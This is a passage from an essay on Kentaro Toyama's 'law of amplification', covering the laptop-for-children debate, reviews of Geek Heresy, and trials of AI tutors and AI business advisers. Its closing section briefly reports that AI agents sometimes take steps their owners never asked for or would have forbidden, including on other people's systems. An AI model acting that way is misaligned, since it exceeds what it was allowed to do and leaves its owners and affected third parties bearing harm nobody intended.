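On his blog, Toyama went through Negroponte's case point by point. He agreed that children are natural learners, but said they still need adults to keep them working through long division. Negroponte's price of $1 a week left out electricity, internet access, training and repairs, and India was spending at most $200 a year on each pupil, mostly on teachers' salaries. Toyama made a mistake in one calculation. As many as 30 percent of Uruguay's laptops were out of service at any time, and he treated this as a loss of 30 percent every year, which would leave only about a quarter after four years. But some of the broken laptops were presumably waiting for repair and would return to use.

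Toyama still had the much stronger argument. The ten-year trial in Peru later found no significant academic benefit. Parenting for Digital Future's *Inside the digital society* (2021) reports that only about 1 percent of children given laptops used them to learn computing skills. It adds that these children tended to come from wealthier homes that already had computers, which is the pattern Toyama's law predicts.

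Toyama had more trouble with two other points from that evening. José Gómez-Márquez, who designs medical devices for poor countries, argued that engineers can build tools that work even in hostile conditions. Toyama struggled to answer on stage. He wrote afterward that someone in the system must still want the problem solved, and that Gómez-Márquez had accepted this in conversation. Glennerster brought up vaccines, which Toyama called a "partial counterexample" because it is hard to use a vaccine for harm. He added that weak supply chains keep vaccines from many children in poor countries. That is a good argument for better clinics, but it concerns only delivery, and Toyama himself observed when arguing against Negroponte that a vaccine requires no effort from the child.

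### What the book adds

*Geek Heresy* extends its argument well beyond computers to the "packaged intervention," which the Claremont Review of Books quotes Toyama as defining as an "easily replicable partial solution meant to address a social problem." Examples include microcredit, elections, vaccines, and cash payments to families who meet certain conditions. *Geek Heresy, by Kentaro Toyama* (Kripke, 2015) explains that such packages need a "substrate of positive intent and high capacity," which is in short supply wherever social problems persist.

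The second half of the book is about building that substrate. Toyama calls the process "intrinsic growth" and divides it into heart, mind and will, which Moyer (2016), in *Ed Tech Heresy*, explains as intention, discernment and self-control. Heart is roughly what Toyama earlier called intent, except that the intent must be good. Mind and will belong to capacity. He applies all three to organizations and countries as well as individuals, and mainly recommends mentorship to develop them.

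Toyama advises people who still want to use technology to find or build human forces that share their goals, use packaged interventions to amplify those forces, and avoid handing out the interventions indiscriminately. Jim Fruchterman, the founder of the technology nonprofit Benetech, lists these three steps in Benetech's *Geek Heresy*. Moyer describes a small example of the first step, in which Toyama learned from hard experience in an after-school program that laptops needed a few rules, such as closing them during demonstrations and using them only for class activities.

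One of his larger examples is Ashesi University in Ghana, which Patrick Awuah, a former Microsoft engineer, founded to educate future African leaders. Ashesi fits the argument because it develops people over years and does not depend on a product that others can copy cheaply. But universities select their students and mentors usually choose promising people, so some of the later success of those they teach reflects qualities they already had. This weakens Ashesi as evidence, and Toyama finds the same weakness in technology pilots. Education and mentoring may also amplify existing intent and capacity, in which case they too would do the least for people who have little of either.

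### The reviews

Many reviewers admired Toyama's diagnosis but found his remedy thin. The historian Henry Reichman, in AAUP's *Challenging the Technological Quick Fix*, strongly recommended the first five chapters but called the later solutions "little more than an awkward pastiche" of anecdotes and simplified psychology. Roberts (2016), in *Kentaro Toyama*, thought that moving from intent and capacity to heart, mind and will made the argument less clear. The reviewer for the Stanford Social Innovation Review wanted a framework to follow and noted that nurturing people does not scale well. Toyama had already accepted that point about scale, since his case against the "myth of scale" depends on it.

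The lack of instructions is more frustrating because the task is so difficult. Gawain Kripke, then policy director at Oxfam America, wanted to know how to judge whether a country, a partner organization or a person is ready for a given intervention, a judgment on which the first of Toyama's three steps depends. Kripke was also surprised that Toyama, a technologist, wrote so little about technology. Toyama hardly distinguishes one kind from another. His remark about vaccines suggests that he could have started with how much effort each kind requires. A vaccine requires no effort from the child, a mobile payment takes a moment and serves a wish the sender already has, and schooling takes years of effort from pupils and teachers. The law is most convincing for tools that require the most sustained effort.

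Several critics objected that the book avoids politics. Roberts wanted a fuller account of how power, race, gender and class keep people poor, and Kripke found mentorship "a pretty mild response to some of the horrors the world faces." Lehmann, in *Why Silicon Valley Won't Solve the World's Problems*, objected to a line in which Toyama equates political will with "mass intrinsic growth," because Lehmann takes political will to mean directly challenging unearned privilege. Toyama had told the 2010 forum that using technology for progressive ends requires political commitment, which he treated as a matter of intent. But people's intentions conflict, and Pedro Ferreira, a reader commenting on the ICT4D Jester's *Boston Review* post (2010), asked how anyone could identify the overall intent of a place where a militia rules over people it oppresses. A tool might strengthen either side, and so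 change what the society pursues. Toyama had already told Ferreira that technology can help marginalized people if the institutions behind it are progressive, but that doesn't resolve cases where institutions are fighting each other.

The Claremont reviewer objected instead that Toyama writes as if people could build good character from scratch. The reviewer argues that character grows out of inherited moral and religious traditions, and that religious revivals helped bring about American reforms such as the abolition of slavery. This objection raises a serious question about where good intentions come from, but it matters less for Toyama's practical advice, since the reviewer agrees that paying for good teachers is better than donating unneeded computers.

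Fruchterman liked the three steps but thought the book went too far in criticizing vaccines, elections, cash transfers and randomized trials. He wrote that its biggest mistake was portraying social entrepreneurs as ruthless businesspeople, even though Toyama's own heroes, including the founders of Ashesi, are what everybody else calls social entrepreneurs.

A reader who commented on Fruchterman's review objected that Toyama could credit any success to the good people behind it. The commenter suggested adapting a tool that had worked in Kenya with good local partners in South Sudan and running another trial there. That would test whether the tool also works in another country, but not whether its success depends on good partners.

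## Does the law hold for AI?

Toyama developed the law of amplification from kiosks, phones and school laptops, none of which could do a skilled person's job. AI systems now write, draw, program and give advice, so they might supply the ability that the Indian projects lacked. Toyama, who trained in AI, expects the law to hold for some time and is pessimistic about the results.

### What Toyama expects

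In January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, The Conversation asked Toyama and four other researchers about AI and creative work. He expected computers to match and then exceed human intelligence. He thought people would still value some human performances, as they do in chess, but that few readers care who drew the picture beside a magazine article. He predicted that creative workers with skills no machine had would become richer but fewer, and that the owners of creative technology would become "the new mega-rich." He did not mention amplification in his answer.

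That September, Toyama applied the law to AI in an essay for *AI in Arts and Entertainment*, a debate by Abramovitch, Hervey and colleagues on the website Divided We Fall. He wrote that ChatGPT helps honest writers brainstorm but also helps bad students cheat, and that face recognition helps responsible police catch suspects but misleads sloppy officials into arresting innocent people. He based his forecast for jobs on how factory owners had used earlier machines to replace workers whenever they could. He predicted that a company that can get illustrations for $20 a month will not keep paying an illustrator's salary.

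Toyama rejects the hope that AI will only assist people. If one person with AI can do the work of ten, he argues, the company no longer needs the other nine. This is true only if the company wants no more work done than before. If illustrations become so cheap that it orders three times as many, it still needs three people. His remedy does follow from the Law of Amplification. Since the problem is what people want to do with the machines, he looks to legislation, contracts and social norms. He also praised the Hollywood writers who were then on strike.

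His most testable forecast is about farming. In the abstract of a talk for ICTforAg (2023), a conference on digital agriculture, he predicted that AI would make well-resourced farms more efficient but have "little direct impact on low-income smallholder farming." He argued that physical constraints, a lack of money and a limited ability to absorb advice hold poor farmers back. Digital Green, the video project he helped start, has since built an AI adviser for such farmers. To test his forecast with it, researchers would have to measure harvests and incomes as well as the number of questions farmers ask, because better information did not get farmers in Niger a better price.

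In *What Good is AI for Good?*, the abstract of a Harvard talk, Toyama (2024) asked whether AI would break the pattern of technologies that promised to change the world and fell short. He offered the law as a way to predict where AI would help. In a Stanford model, AI raises average wages and reduces wage inequality. According to *Can artificial intelligence reduce wage inequality?* (Hindi, 2026), the model allows AI to eliminate jobs, make workers more productive, or simplify tasks so that less skilled people can do them. Asked about the model in January 2026, Toyama called its assumptions "rickety" and its conclusion not credible. He was right that one model settles little, but the third possibility deserves more attention because it would raise the floor for less skilled workers, and some evidence supports it.

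By March 2026, Toyama also worried that people lose something when ChatGPT writes the first draft of what they ought to write themselves, according to *Are we doomed by AI?*, a University of Michigan profile (Hindi, 2026). He bans laptops and phones in some of his courses and gives quizzes on paper. His worry goes beyond amplification, because here the technology reduces the capacity of people who may be able and well-intentioned.

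### Whose good?

Abeba Birhane, who runs the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reaches a similar conclusion about AI for social good. Birhane (2026) argues in *AI for Good* that hunger and violence against women call for political will and negotiation, which no technology can provide. Toyama would agree, but he mostly asks whether the local school or clinic can use the tool, while Birhane asks who is selling it and why. She thinks the phrase "AI for good" lets companies such as Microsoft and Google deflect criticism while they worsen inequality and environmental damage.

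They also disagree, at least implicitly, about the tools. Toyama blames wrongful arrests on sloppy officials. Birhane holds that the data behind current AI systems already reflect stereotypes and inequality, so good intentions are not enough. If she is right, a careful police department could still do harm with a biased system, and the department's conduct alone would not explain that harm.

Birhane wants governments to demand evidence of benefit before they adopt AI, and to support small community projects that make no grand claims. She says she knows of many such projects doing excellent work, but she does not name any or give results, so her recommendation still needs the kind of evidence she wants governments to demand for AI.

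### AI tutors

Education now has a good deal of that evidence. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone in which Google and the nonprofit Fab AI tested a tutoring feature of Google's chatbot Gemini. The trial included 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools. Half the classes, chosen at random, used Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. In these lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned.

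Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.49. Google had an interest in the result, but an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

The stronger pupils gained more. The benefit grew by 0.195 for each additional standard deviation in a pupil's starting score. If that relationship is a straight line, a pupil who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and a pupil who started one below gained about 0.06. This is the positive *d* that the law requires, and it did not appear in the trials of older software. The researchers suspect that weak reading, unfamiliarity with computers and low motivation held the weaker pupils back. These factors are close to the ones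 Toyama lists.

Teachers and school monitors also did much of the work. *Teaching with Gemini* describes the program as "not a technological fix" and says the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's. A monitor at every school charged the devices and dealt with faults. Better teachers cannot explain the gain, because teachers in both groups took the same one-day course and many taught both kinds of class. But the Gemini classes also got a new style of lesson, with pair work and discussion, and the trial cannot separate the effect of that style from the effect of the software.

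In Tennessee the teachers left more to the pupils. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools over two years. They randomly chose one or two grades in each school. Pupils in those grades who were behind in mathematics spent their daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises. An AI tutor called Khanmigo was always one click away and gave hints but not answers. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with other practice software.

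Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without the AI. This may be because pupils made little use of the AI. According to the message logs, nearly every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil wrote to it in only 17 percent of the sessions in which he or she got something wrong. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no increase in its use.

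Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for any "keen, engaged student" but that most students do not use it that way. Toyama has said much the same about telecenters and home computers. On his account, some pupils should still have pulled ahead, but Oreopoulos and Low found no clear difference in gains between pupils with higher and lower earlier scores. This is weak evidence against his law, because all the pupils came from remedial classes, the study could rule out only large differences, and a pupil with a low score may still be keen.

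Rori, a simpler tutor that teaches mathematics through WhatsApp messages, did better in a poorer place. Oreopoulos and Low cite a study of it in 11 Ghanaian schools. Here too, the schools set aside time during the day, and with two sessions a week pupils gained about 0.36 standard deviations. The result shows that a cheap AI service can help children in poor countries, though an average gain doesn't show whether the weaker pupils shared in it.

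### Two universities' worth of contradiction

Access to an AI tutor lowered students' grades in an American trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large public university, reported by Liu, Sweet and colleagues in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Comparing sections of the same course, they found that access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and students' activity on the course website by 0.90. Across all courses, the loss in grades was 0.29, though this result is less statistically certain. The estimated losses were greater for students whose parents had not been to university.

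The widening gap fits Toyama's forecast about inequality. The average loss is harder to explain, because a large university has trained staff, working computers, and students who chose to be there. Toyama could say the tutor amplified the students' wish to do less work. His later worry about ChatGPT's first drafts seems to explain the loss better, since students who skip the exercises lose the practice that would have made them more capable.

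Instructors got the opposite result when they designed the AI themselves. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports gains of 0.26 standard deviations at the class level and 0.32 at the student level. The researchers encouraged instructors to build tools for problems in their own courses, such as a lack of feedback outside class hours. This resembles Toyama's advice to find people who already share the goal and then give them technology. But the tools, courses and students all differed from those in the trial by Liu and colleagues, so the instructors' involvement is only one possible reason for the better result. The 19-university trial was also too small to tell which kinds of tool worked best.

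Another experiment fits neither amplification nor floor-raising. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a single study session without AI raised test scores by 1.02 standard deviations, and access to AI added about a quarter of that. Scores in the middle of the range rose, while those at the top and bottom hardly changed. Perhaps the weakest students could not use the help and the strongest did not need it. If so, the law cannot be a straight line relating capacity to benefit, and whether a trial finds that more capable students gain more or less from AI will depend on which students it recruits.

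### Advice at work

Studies of work are more sharply divided. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran an experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI adviser for help over WhatsApp, and the rest received an ordinary business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to sales and profits. But businesses that had been doing well did roughly 15 to 20 percent better with it, depending on the version of the paper, while those that had been doing badly did 8 to 10 percent worse.

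This trial fits the law better than any other AI trial. The researchers measured performance before the technology arrived, and everyone in the treatment group got the same adviser. Those who had been performing well gained, while those who had been performing poorly lost. The result also matches Toyama's suggestion that the multiplier can fall below 1.

The best-known study on the other side is *Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025). They examined about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company that gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant read each customer's messages and suggested replies, which the agent could use or ignore. Agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled improved by about 30 percent, while the best got slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The company did not assign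 the assistant at random, but the gradual introduction let the researchers compare agents who had it with agents still waiting.

Oreopoulos and Low describe a similar case in teaching, an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which an AI system suggested to human tutors what to say next. The tutors' pupils became four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gains were largest for the least experienced tutors.

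Toyama could answer that the support company amplified its own capacity. The assistant had learned from past conversations, including those of the best agents, and it passed their methods on to beginners. That is true of the company, but the software also supplied much of a skill that the beginners lacked. Under the 2011 form of the law, technology cannot do this.

The results in Kenya and the call center probably differ because of who has to judge the advice. A support agent handles one customer's problem at a time, often one that colleagues have solved before, and soon learns whether the reply worked. A shopkeeper who asks how to increase sales may get five suggestions that all sound sensible, though two would ruin the shop, and has to choose among them. This distinction, which Toyama does not draw, would explain why AI sometimes improves the work of weaker users and sometimes widens the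 gap between them and stronger ones. It would also mean that his law holds most strongly where the user must supply the judgment.

### When the machine does the job

In all of these studies, a person still did the work. The claim that technology cannot substitute for missing capacity is harder to defend when AI does the whole job. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, which clients once paid for, at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

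A charity that cannot afford a designer can now use AI to get some design work done. Toyama can hardly deny this, since his own forecast for illustrators depends on it. If AI can replace a company's illustrator, it can also illustrate a village newspaper that never had one.

The best reply, which Toyama suggests but does not spell out, is that AI amplified the company owners' wish for cheaper pictures, and the workers' capacity did not matter. This explains why he expects the profits to go to the owners and thinks contracts and laws will determine how many people lose their jobs. In The Curious Advantage Podcast, he adds that the last 50 years give no reason to trust corporations to keep employing people when a machine is cheaper. He wants much higher taxes on the rich, partly as practice for a universal basic income.

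However, the reply gives up half of the law. If the owner needs only the intention and the money, and the machine provides the skill, then technology has substituted for capacity. The reply also changes the advice for donors. A well-meaning clinic with few trained staff was a poor place to try new technology under the original law, but it could be among the best under the revised one, provided that somebody there can tell a good result from a bad one. That condition matters because even the best agent's work falls short of a professional's on more than half of the projects in the index. A more skillful machine also won't make the people in charge of the clinic care whether patients recover if they don't already.

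The reply also shifts the question to a kind of inequality that none of these trials can measure. The trials compare one user with another, while Toyama's main fear is about the gap between people who own AI and people who used to be paid for what it does. A call center's assistant might bring the newest agents closer to the best, and the company might then widen the other gap by deciding that it needs half as many agents.

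### When nobody asked for it

Toyama said on the podcast that the law also assumes only people have intentions, and allowed that "AI might be different." He thinks that as people begin to treat AI as if it had a will of its own, or let it make more of their decisions, "some of it will not just be amplification." He expects this to happen gradually, with AI acting mostly as a powerful amplifier in the meantime.

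The change has already begun. AI agents sometimes take steps that neither their makers nor their users asked for. Amplification means that people get more of what they were already trying to do, so an agent that does something its owner would have forbidden has not amplified the owner's intent. Toyama's defenders could again point to the owner, who chose to run the agent and gave it access to other people's systems. The owner may well be to blame for carelessness, but still did not intend what the agent did.
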